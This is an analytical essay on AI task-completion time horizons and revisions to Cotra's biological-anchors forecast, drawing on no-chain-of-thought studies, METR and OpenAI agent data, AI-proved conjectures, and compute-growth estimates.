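Reasoning models write out their thoughts, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models can do without one. The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and other subjects. Prompts and output restrictions made each model answer immediately. The main results use questions with very short answers, often a single token, so that a model has no room to reason in the answer itself.

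The researchers estimated how long each question would take a person with pencil, paper and a calculator. They used measured times for some questions, ran small trials for others and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest. As a second measure of difficulty, they gave each question to o3-mini, an older reasoning model, eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it needed to get the right answer. They then fitted the kind of curve METR uses.

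GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens. The horizon in minutes had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (interval 167 to 691 days). METR found a doubling time of about half that for agents that can reason in writing. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separate after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

At one doubling every 373 days, the horizon without writing grew about eightfold in the three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports tests of the model on coding tasks with a median human completion time of 20 hours, which is 400 times its horizon without writing. GPT-5.5 does such tasks by taking many short steps and keeping notes. Epoch AI reaches the same view from other evidence. It says reinforcement learning lets models make good use of longer outputs but doesn't seem to fit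 more steps into each pass through the network.

The three-minute figure is already out of date. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, some of the same researchers estimate the newer model's time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They had forecast 7 minutes by 2028. The UK's AI Security Institute got 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

Astra's time horizon is uncertain. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the question sets, which left little information for fitting the curve, and the resulting estimate was two and a half hours. The estimate fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer questions and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. A commenter objected that nobody knows Astra would fail them, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The horizon also varies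 widely by subject, from about 15 seconds on one kind of number puzzle to a couple of hours on spotting sabotage in another model's actions.

Even if Astra can do 40 minutes of work without writing, a working week is 60 times as long, so long tasks are still chains of shorter steps. This fits the short-horizon anchor well, since a model can practise short steps with quick feedback, but someone has to decide what the steps are. In the same discussion of ryan_greenblatt's post, one person argued that people also do long projects as a series of tasks shorter than a day, including working out what to do next. Another replied that someone could be able to do every component without knowing which components the project needs. The first person answered that a manager who divides up a project is doing a short task too. That seems right for familiar kinds of project, but with an unfamiliar one the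 manager may have to wait until the project ends for feedback on whether the division was any good, which is a long horizon.

Chains of thought also move some of the computation from training to use. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computation when answering. Epoch AI considers the estimate shaky, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis and later methods improve at more than twice the rate in some tests. The anchors count only training compute, so they leave out the extra computation a model uses when it handles long tasks by writing more.

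### How errors add up

A chain of steps is only useful if the errors don't pile up. Ord proposed a simple model of this in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human working time. Then

Chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of an hour, and its 99% horizon less than a minute. Ord found that this fitted METR's early data fairly well.

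If the model is right, an agent with a horizon ten times as long fails a tenth as often per minute. It doesn't need any skill specific to long tasks, and developers could get the whole improvement by making short steps more reliable. That would favour the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

Newer agents don't follow the formula closely. For Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, the formula predicts a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task and 10% on a 40-hour task, while METR's fitted curve gives 82% and 33%. The agent fails more often than the formula predicts on short tasks and less often on long ones, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. GPT-5's results also suggest this, since it passed some tasks near its horizon on every attempt and failed others every time. Random slips would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. Many failures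 therefore come from something the agent can't do at all, and making its steps more reliable wouldn't fix those.

Readers discussing the results of the study that tested models without written reasoning noticed an odder pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on questions that take people under a minute and on those that take an hour, but badly on five-minute ones. A constant failure rate can't produce that pattern. However, almost all the short-answer questions longer than half an hour came from a single set, so the pattern may reflect that set more than question length.

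In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examined how a model's accuracy on each step affects the length of task it can complete. They first calculated that a model that gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake has an even chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement too small to notice on a short test can make a task ten times as long feasible.

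The experiment removed the need for knowledge and planning. The researchers gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, told it at every turn which words to look up, and asked it to keep a running total. Small models got the first step right almost every time but later lost track, while larger models kept an accurate total for much longer. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, whereas the simple arithmetic assumes it stays constant. It fell partly because models made more mistakes when they could see earlier mistakes in their own record. The researchers confirmed this by planting errors in the record, which lowered accuracy in larger models as well.

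Models trained to reason in writing mostly didn't have this problem. They could also do far more steps in one turn: GPT-5 managed over 1,000, while large models that answered without reasoning managed only a handful. Perfect accuracy on single steps was not enough for a long task, which is some evidence for the longer horizons. But the improvement seems to have come from training like DeepSeek's for R1, which was mostly on single problems with checkable answers, and it carried over to a task with hundreds of steps. So training on fairly short problems helped a lot with carrying out a known plan. The experiment supplied that plan, so the result is much weaker evidence about projects in which the agent has to make its own.

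## Long projects, judgment and real research work

An agent that makes its own plan must judge which direction is worth taking before it has any results. Feedback on that judgment comes late and is sometimes never clear. If models are good at checkable tasks but poor at this kind of work, that gap is the best remaining evidence for the medium- and long-horizon anchors.

### METR's judgment tasks

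Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's task suite in November 2026 and included some tasks that can't be scored automatically. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, less well than people did. The second task probably uses LMCA, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) had already used in September to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

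Accounts of the first task differ. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use, but also quotes METR's rating of Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal's weaker claim is probably closer to the truth, because a design even slightly above the bar is hardly useless. His account also means that models improved at this task within a year.

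When a model scores philosophical arguments badly, the cause is that the right answer is unclear, not that the task is long, since a person can score one in minutes. Unreliable feedback lengthens Cotra's effective horizon just as slow feedback does, because the model has to process more data before anyone can tell whether a change made it better. If one useful signal took 100 ten-minute arguments, the horizon would be about 17 hours, within the medium band. But developers can make the feedback more reliable by asking several people to rate each argument. At ten minutes a rating, a million ratings would take about 170,000 hours, or less than a year for 100 full-time raters. This would mainly require a lot of money for wages, rather than more FLOP.

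Feedback on the design of an evaluation is slow as well as unclear. A researcher may not learn whether a test was worth building until it has been run on several models, or perhaps until the next generation of models has come out. Poor results here would be expected if models need practice with feedback that slow, but also if developers had simply not trained them on this kind of work.

Both tasks provide limited evidence. METR has only a few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to tell how fast models are improving at them. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models did worse on them.

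### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a much larger body of real work, the research tasks that its staff give to coding agents. OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person and how often agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The other two come from fitting METR's curve to those figures, using the geometric midpoint of each band, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the task length.

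| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two data points determine the curve exactly, so they can't test whether it is right, and the 80% horizons are far below the range of the data. Still, the implied 50% horizon in October is about 18 times shorter than the one METR measured on checkable tasks, which was a working week. The implied horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks.

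The details of this result don't fit the longer-horizon anchors very well, though it seems at first to favour them. If a task in the longer band were equivalent to two tasks from the shorter band in a row, agents in October would have completed 0.46 × 0.46 = 21% of the longer tasks, but they completed 35%. Since March, success had also risen proportionally more in the longer band. If agents lacked the ability to work over long periods, their success should fall steeply as tasks get longer, and there is no sign of that up to eight hours.

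The results by type of task support the same conclusion. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats the second kind as core software engineering. An engineer can usually find out fairly quickly whether serving code works and how fast it runs. If slow feedback were the main obstacle, agents should do comparatively well at writing this code. Their poor results suggest that they lack specialist skill or knowledge of OpenAI's own systems.

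An agent that needs correcting once in a day's work can still save a researcher a lot of time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, notes that over the previous six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A developer could also train on these corrections, since each one provides feedback well before the end of the task.

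Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and they may have chosen harder ones as the agents improved. If so, the table understates the improvement. The table could also make agents look better than they are if researchers keep the most awkward work for themselves.

### Naam's argument

The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks figures like these show that the best-known forecasts are badly wrong. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons in internal data from OpenAI and Google with those expected from METR's measurements. He calculated the expected METR-style horizons from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizon was 33 times the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times the one in Google's.

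Faisal's summary puts the real horizons at about 9 minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure agrees with the table above. Naam also compared the companies' data with 26.7 hours, his reconstruction of the best horizon available on September 1, and the ratios rose to 177 for Google and 133 for OpenAI. The gap is large in every comparison, but its size varies a good deal.

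He attributes this to selection, because a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than most real work, even in computer science. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* had already criticised METR's earlier tasks as unrealistic, pointing out that METR itself had listed automatic scoring among the ways its tasks differ from real ones. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

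He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The table shows a similarly slow rise from March, with the 80% horizon up by only about a third, but the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold over the same period. Agents got much better at tasks they had usually failed, but did not become reliable on short ones. Naam is right that this unreliability matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. For the anchors, the 50% horizon is at least as informative, because it shows that agents are learning to do longer real tasks.

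Naam considers three objections to his comparison, one of which is that ECI may not be the best measure. This affects the exact ratios more than the conclusion, because comparing OpenAI's data directly with METR's working week, without ECI, still gives a factor of 18 at the 50% level.

Some of the tasks may also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use a file it can't access. Impossible tasks cap the success rate and lower the 80% horizon in particular. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 54% and 41% of the possible ones in the two bands, which implies a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 33 minutes. That would halve Naam's gap for OpenAI.

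The last objection is that Anthropic, which has published much less of this kind of data, may be far ahead of the other two. For the objection to hold, Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months, because a factor of 33 takes that long at one doubling every 3.6 months.

Some evidence points to unusually fast progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly. The finding also concerns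 the speed of research, not the length of task an agent can finish alone.

That difference limits what follows from Naam's argument. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effects. If agents that rarely finish a day's work unaided can already help to double the pace of research at one company, an agent may not need a horizon of months to have large effects. The short real-world horizons count against forecasts that use METR's chart as a measure of all work, but they are much weaker evidence about how much compute it would take to train the long-horizon skills.

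### A conjecture proved on the third day

The clearest cases of AI systems solving problems that people had spent years on come from mathematics. One is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved using its own research system and a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes the run.

Quantum computers can solve some problems with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs, but the best-known examples depend on the input having a special pattern. The conjecture arose when Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could have such an advantage on yes-or-no questions when the input is random.

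Other researchers had already shown that if a quantum computer takes T looks at a string of bits, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T and with values between 0 and 1. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial varies much at all, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. In PSI's example,

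f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02.

If there is always an influential bit, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats until no bit has much influence left. The polynomial is then nearly constant, so the computer can estimate roughly how likely the quantum computer was to answer "yes". For most inputs, the number of bits it reads grows only as a fixed power of T, which rules out an exponential advantage.

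Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that some specialists and graduate students built whole research programmes around the problem, which he and Ambainis posed in 2009. They proved many special cases, but an attempt at the full result in 2019 turned out to be wrong. PSI's system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. Human experts have since read and understood the proof.

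Three days is less surprising than it sounds, because the work can be done in parallel. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of the model works five times as fast as a person. In 72 hours, one copy then does 360 hours of work, or nine working weeks, and 100 copies do 18 working years. The system's proof also builds on ideas that mathematicians had already published, and four Stanford researchers had settled an important special case only that August. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years.

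Even so, the result fits poorly with the long-horizon anchor, which has a median horizon of a year on the theory that a model learns year-long work from year-long episodes. Anthropic almost certainly didn't train the model on millions of year-long attempts at open conjectures. The model applied what it had learned from much shorter work to a problem that specialists had worked on for 17 years. Finding a proof also takes some judgment, since a mathematician has to guess which approaches are promising long before any of them works. Models seem able to learn this kind of judgment in a field where the final answer can be checked.

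It isn't clear how much the model itself contributed, because Aaronson says he doesn't know what role PSI's surrounding software played. Either way, the result doesn't support the long-horizon anchor, because software that breaks a long search into manageable parts is another way to do without long-horizon training.

Another case came in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of Riemann's 1859 conjecture. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). At 100 lines a day, a person would need almost 700 working years to write that much, though machine-written proofs are probably longer than they need to be.

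OpenAI's models also found that the exact exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers must grow with their size. The harder half was proving that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

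A list of successes like these doesn't give a success rate. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture wasn't in the large batch of AI-generated results OpenAI released in October, since he assumed the company had tried it. A model that proves one famous conjecture in ten doesn't have a 50% horizon of a year on such problems. We also can't infer how many hours of work a problem would take from how long it has stayed open.

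Proofs also suit AI systems unusually well. Lean can check each intermediate result as soon as it is written, so a project that takes months may give useful feedback every few minutes. Wrong turns waste little besides compute, so the system can make up for mediocre judgment by trying many approaches. Someone else has also usually chosen the question. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Aaronson and Ambainis had to see that a question about quantum computers came down to a statement about polynomials, and that this statement was worth years of other people's time. METR's evaluation-design task requires something closer to that judgment than to proving a given statement.

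The proofs are strong evidence that a model doesn't need long-horizon training for a project merely because the project is long, but they don't settle whether this holds when nobody can check the parts.

### Dividing up long work

In the March 2026 post where she revised her view of AI agents, Cotra also argued that much of the world's long work may not be long in the relevant sense.

She argues that an hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on all the earlier ones. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide, but the parts still affect one another. For a month's work, a team can feasibly write a design document and split up the pieces, and this may even be the fastest way to do it. Projects that take years nearly always have milestones and teams. She thinks most software projects of many months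 are really collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, much as a test with 100 sums is really 100 half-minute tasks.

If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some would divide up the goal, others would do the pieces, and all would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole.

In Cotra's formula, dividing up the work this way would reduce training compute more than 300-fold from the long-horizon median of 1e38 FLOP. An 80-hour horizon is about nine times the medium-horizon median of 8.8 hours, so training would take roughly nine times 3e34 FLOP, or 3e35. That is still far more than any existing run has used, so dividing up the work weakens the long-horizon anchor more than the medium-horizon one.

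Cotra doesn't expect the scheme to work fully. People on a team benefit from a shared sense of the larger purpose that the written tasks don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that workers wouldn't need that sense might itself be a two-month task. She also allows that a mathematician who spends a year struggling with one hard conjecture may be doing a true year-long task.

The autumn's proofs weaken that last exception, at least where a program can check the answer. The problem of shared context is more serious, but she pointed out that agents are much cheaper and more patient than people and could keep far more detailed records than any human team would tolerate. She thought the approach might work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

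By March, agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a machine can run) and had moved a large game to a new platform. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Cotra notes that these projects were extremely well specified. She thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such work, when METR's estimate for the best of them was about 12. Having to work out what a project should be seemed to hold agents back more than its length did.

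Her two-month figure also allows a rough estimate of how much long practice might still be necessary. Two working months are about 320 hours, or 13 days of continuous running, which is just inside Cotra's long band. Suppose that such planning tasks are the longest ones that can't be broken up, each gives one useful signal, and the rest of training has the short-horizon median of 32 seconds per signal. If one signal in 10,000 came from a planning task, the average horizon would be about two and a half minutes, well within the short band. If one in 1,000 did, it would be about 20 minutes, at the bottom of the medium band. Reaching the medium-horizon median would require about one in 36. On these assumptions, no mixture of such tasks could reach the long-horizon median of a year, because the longest of them lasts only 13 days. Reaching a year would require feedback so unreliable that each useful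 signal took about 30 attempts.

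## How forecasters revised the anchors

Since 2020 several forecasters, including Cotra, have reworked her model, and most have arrived at earlier dates for transformative AI. In the model, the date depends on how much compute transformative AI requires and how fast developers' effective compute grows. Effective compute is raw FLOP multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The anchors concern only the compute requirement, so a forecaster can move the date by decades without revising any anchor.

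The revisions are also judgments about evidence, much of which earlier sections have covered. If a forecaster revised an estimate because language models kept improving, treating both the improvement and the revision as evidence would count the improvement twice.

### Cotra's second thoughts

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of its arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The second change multiplies the odds by about three, which implies she treated what she had learned as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. By her own account, most of the revision came from further thought and conversation rather than from events.

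Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She now thought a model would only need to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of that work. If people would need ten more years to build an automated scientist, for example, AI that made their field ten times as productive would cut that to one. A model that does AI research can also be smaller than one that does every kind of research, and probably needs less training on long tasks.

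Cotra had argued for long horizons because she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person. She now thought the first transformative models could do without that ability. A coding model can train on an enormous amount of existing code, and most of the reasoning behind a program is in some sense visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and failed work behind it.

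Cotra gave short horizons more weight because she now thought a model could be transformative while doing less. She had not seen evidence that efficient learning took little compute to train. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples, but a person does that in seconds, so it was little evidence about skills that take a person weeks to learn.

She also added an anchor called "GPT-N", for a roughly brain-sized language model with a horizon of about one second. Her original short-horizon median was 32 seconds, so in her formula the change cuts the training compute required from 1e31 FLOP to about 3e29. She expected any reinforcement learning afterwards to need many orders of magnitude less data than the main training run. That has held up for the number of training signals, but not for compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took more than half of two leading companies'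 compute by late 2026.

Her other changes had little to do with the anchors. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by almost a factor of ten, and she now expected profits from early AI products to pay for faster research. Both changes pointed to an earlier date. Chinchilla pointed to a later one, because a network of a given size turned out to need more training data.

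### Hobbhahn's weights

Marius Hobbhahn changed the weights more openly. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he put his own numbers into Cotra's model and published a best-guess version and an aggressive one.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 24% | 40% |
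| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Model's computation compared with a brain's | 10 times | About a third | A tenth |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

He nearly eliminated the genome anchor because he saw no good reason to translate bytes of DNA into parameters. He also cut the evolution anchor, partly because AI can start from human knowledge. In his best guess, he spread the 16 points freed by these cuts over the other four anchors, so even the long-horizon anchor gained a little.

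Hobbhahn's new weights matter much less than his assumption about the size of the model. Averaging the anchors' medians on a logarithmic scale, and leaving out the 10% for "more than any anchor", gives about 3.5e34 FLOP with Cotra's weights and 5e33 with Hobbhahn's best guess, a reduction of about sevenfold. He also assumed a model 30 times smaller than Cotra's. In her formula, with the parameters shrinking in proportion, this cuts the compute for all three neural network anchors by a factor of almost 500.

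Hobbhahn argued that people have to learn from little data and can't learn in parallel, so a brain may have to be bigger than an equally capable artificial network. GPT-4, released the following March, fits this reasoning well because it has a small network and was trained on a huge amount of text.

He also objected to Cotra's discount on low compute requirements, and thought it possible, though not his median expectation, that something like GPT-5 would be transformative. In December 2023 he added that his median was now 2030 or earlier, and that he put substantial probability on AI that could automate most current jobs before 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 without transforming the economy, and most jobs still existed at the start of 2026. Neither outcome he raised was his central forecast, so this counts only mildly against him.

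### Davidson's model and Crox's check

In Cotra's model, AI systems have no effect on AI research until developers reach the requirement. In 2023 Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which weaker systems do part of the research before then. He assumed that full automation would take 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. That is about 2e36 to 9e36 in 2020-equivalent FLOP, depending on how fast algorithms improved in those two years, and falls between the medium- and long-horizon medians.

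Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times less compute than one able to do all of it. Developers would therefore get useful help from AI at around 1e32 FLOP, which would speed up further progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding this speedup moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

John Crox checked the model's inputs in 2025 using Epoch AI's data. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had actually grown 10.7-fold. Raw compute alone grew by a factor of 3.6, which happens to match their forecast for total growth, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 3.0. The earlier models were close on spending and the price of computing, but they didn't account for companies running each training job for longer. Their large error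 was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. But by Crox's own account, he compared growth of about 12-fold a year with 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model, and he also changed the requirement.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
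| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Requirement cut from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's figure of 2030 is an average over scenarios that include both changes. In the most aggressive scenario, AI would automate everything by the end of 2026, a prediction that has clearly failed.

Crox based the new requirement on late-2024 systems such as OpenAI's o1, which he estimated would take about 1e27 FLOP to train with 2022 algorithms. He guessed that these systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, though he admits that this figure is hard to ground in data. In Davidson's model, automating 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1%. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five orders of magnitude, which gives a requirement of 2e32 FLOP. Crox's conservative scenario assumes that the systems automate 1% of tasks and that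 the gap is eight orders of magnitude, which raises the requirement to 1e35 FLOP.

Crox revised the forecast without choosing between anchors. He measured growth directly and estimated the requirement from what AI could already do, not from brains or genomes. But correcting the growth rate alone left the date in 2034, and much of the remaining change came from lowering the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. In 2020-equivalent FLOP, the new requirement falls between the short-horizon and genome medians. Someone who thinks the medium-horizon anchor is right has no reason to accept that requirement.

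### How many years an anchor is worth

Alexander goes further in his retrospective and concludes that the choice of anchor hardly matters. He argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimate. He also thinks the differences between horizons are small compared with the forecast's range of about twelve orders of magnitude of growth.

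He is right about the average, since Cotra's weighted average of about 3.5e34 FLOP is almost the same as the medium-horizon median of 3e34. But the short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of his twelve orders of magnitude.

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it increases tenfold every 1 / log10(g) years. That is 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and just under one year at 10.7-fold. The table starts from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in mid-2020 and gives the year in which a training run would reach each median. The last column is based on an assumed growth rate of 10.7-fold a year until the end of 2030 and 2.5-fold after that, when each tenfold increase takes two and a half years.

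| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year | 10.7, then 2.5 after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 2028 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | 2034 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 2038 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 2040 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 2046 | 2034 | 2040 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 2052 | 2037 | 2047 |

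This is cruder than Cotra's model, which projects spending separately, but it can be checked against current training runs. The fast rate implies a training run of about 4.5e29 FLOP in mid-2026. The largest known run comes to about 4e29 FLOP when converted at Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress.

For the medium-horizon anchor, correcting the growth rate brings the date forward by nine years. Moving from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one delays the date by seven years at the fast rate and more than twelve at the slow one. The choice of anchor matters about as much as the growth-rate error that Alexander blames for the failed forecast. Crox's results support this, since his lower requirement brought the date forward by eight years at the old growth rate and about six at the new one.

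The low anchors also matter more to anyone preparing for an early arrival than an average suggests. Cotra's 2020 model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would leave the median unchanged but remove much of that chance.

The fast rate can't last long enough to reach the highest anchors. Continuing it to 2037 would take raw compute to about 1e33 FLOP, more than a million times the largest known run. Crox thought growth could keep its recent pace only until about 2030, after which a company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on each new generation of data centres. When growth slows, each remaining order of magnitude takes longer, and it matters more which anchor is right.

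### Do agents rule out the "seconds" anchor?

Alexander also uses METR's measurements to narrow the range of horizons. By February 2026, agents could do most tasks that take a person seconds, were making progress on those that take hours, and were close to doing those that take a full day. He considers the anchor with a horizon of seconds ruled out, because agents passed that horizon without becoming AGI.

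This confuses METR's task horizon with Cotra's effective horizon. The short-horizon anchor never implied that a model good at 30-second tasks would transform the economy. Agents that do hours of work after mostly short-horizon training are some evidence for that anchor.

A developer could produce evidence against the anchor only by training a model with roughly 1e31 2020-equivalent FLOP, more than any known run has used, and finding that it still couldn't do long tasks.

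Alexander has a stronger case when he doubts that AGI needs horizons of years. Most projects don't take that long, or people can split them up, as Cotra argued at greater length that March. Alexander asks whether the average employee stays at an AI company for more than a year. If not, a series of people who each stay a year or less can evidently do valuable research.

The example shows that no one person has to work on a project for years. It is weaker evidence about training, because someone who stays eight months may bring judgment from a decade of seeing which projects worked out. A model needs that judgment too, although it might learn it from reading about other people's projects instead of working on its own projects.

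Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously improve itself. He infers that the anchors of seconds, hours and years were all wrong by at least an order of magnitude. That doesn't follow, because the guess is about task length, while the anchors are effective horizons. At GPT-4's ratio between the two, a month of work (about 170 hours) would need an effective horizon of only 17 minutes, on the border between Cotra's short and medium bands.

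The team's forecasting has moved away from biology. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at almost everything. It puts full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point.

During 2026 the team looked for a better way to set the compute requirement, because small assumptions about the future shape of METR's trend led to vastly different dates. Its preferred method uses "coding uplift", which is how many times as fast a company's engineers work with AI. If they work 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. The team estimates how long that gain takes to double and extends the trend to the level it expects from full automation. Like Crox's method, this replaces the anchors with a measurement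 of existing systems and depends on the trend continuing.

### Shared opinions and a longer view

These forecasters were not working independently. Cotra credited conversations with Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Daniel Kokotajlo for parts of her revision. Hobbhahn thanked Kokotajlo and Erdil, and later wrote that Kokotajlo's arguments had repeatedly led him to shorten his timelines. The fact that their revisions all went in the same direction is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had not talked to one another.

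One critic of Alexander's retrospective suspected that social pressure had also shaped the original date, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom over that rate because she had almost no other study of algorithmic progress to draw on. The critic pointed out that Cotra had found several other ways to shorten the forecast in her 2022 revision. Outsiders can't settle the question, but Cotra herself worried that wanting to look consistent made her update too slowly. She also noted that most of her friends already believed in short timelines and that she rarely heard criticism from the other side.

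Ege Erdil, whose work on evolution's computation appeared earlier, still expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

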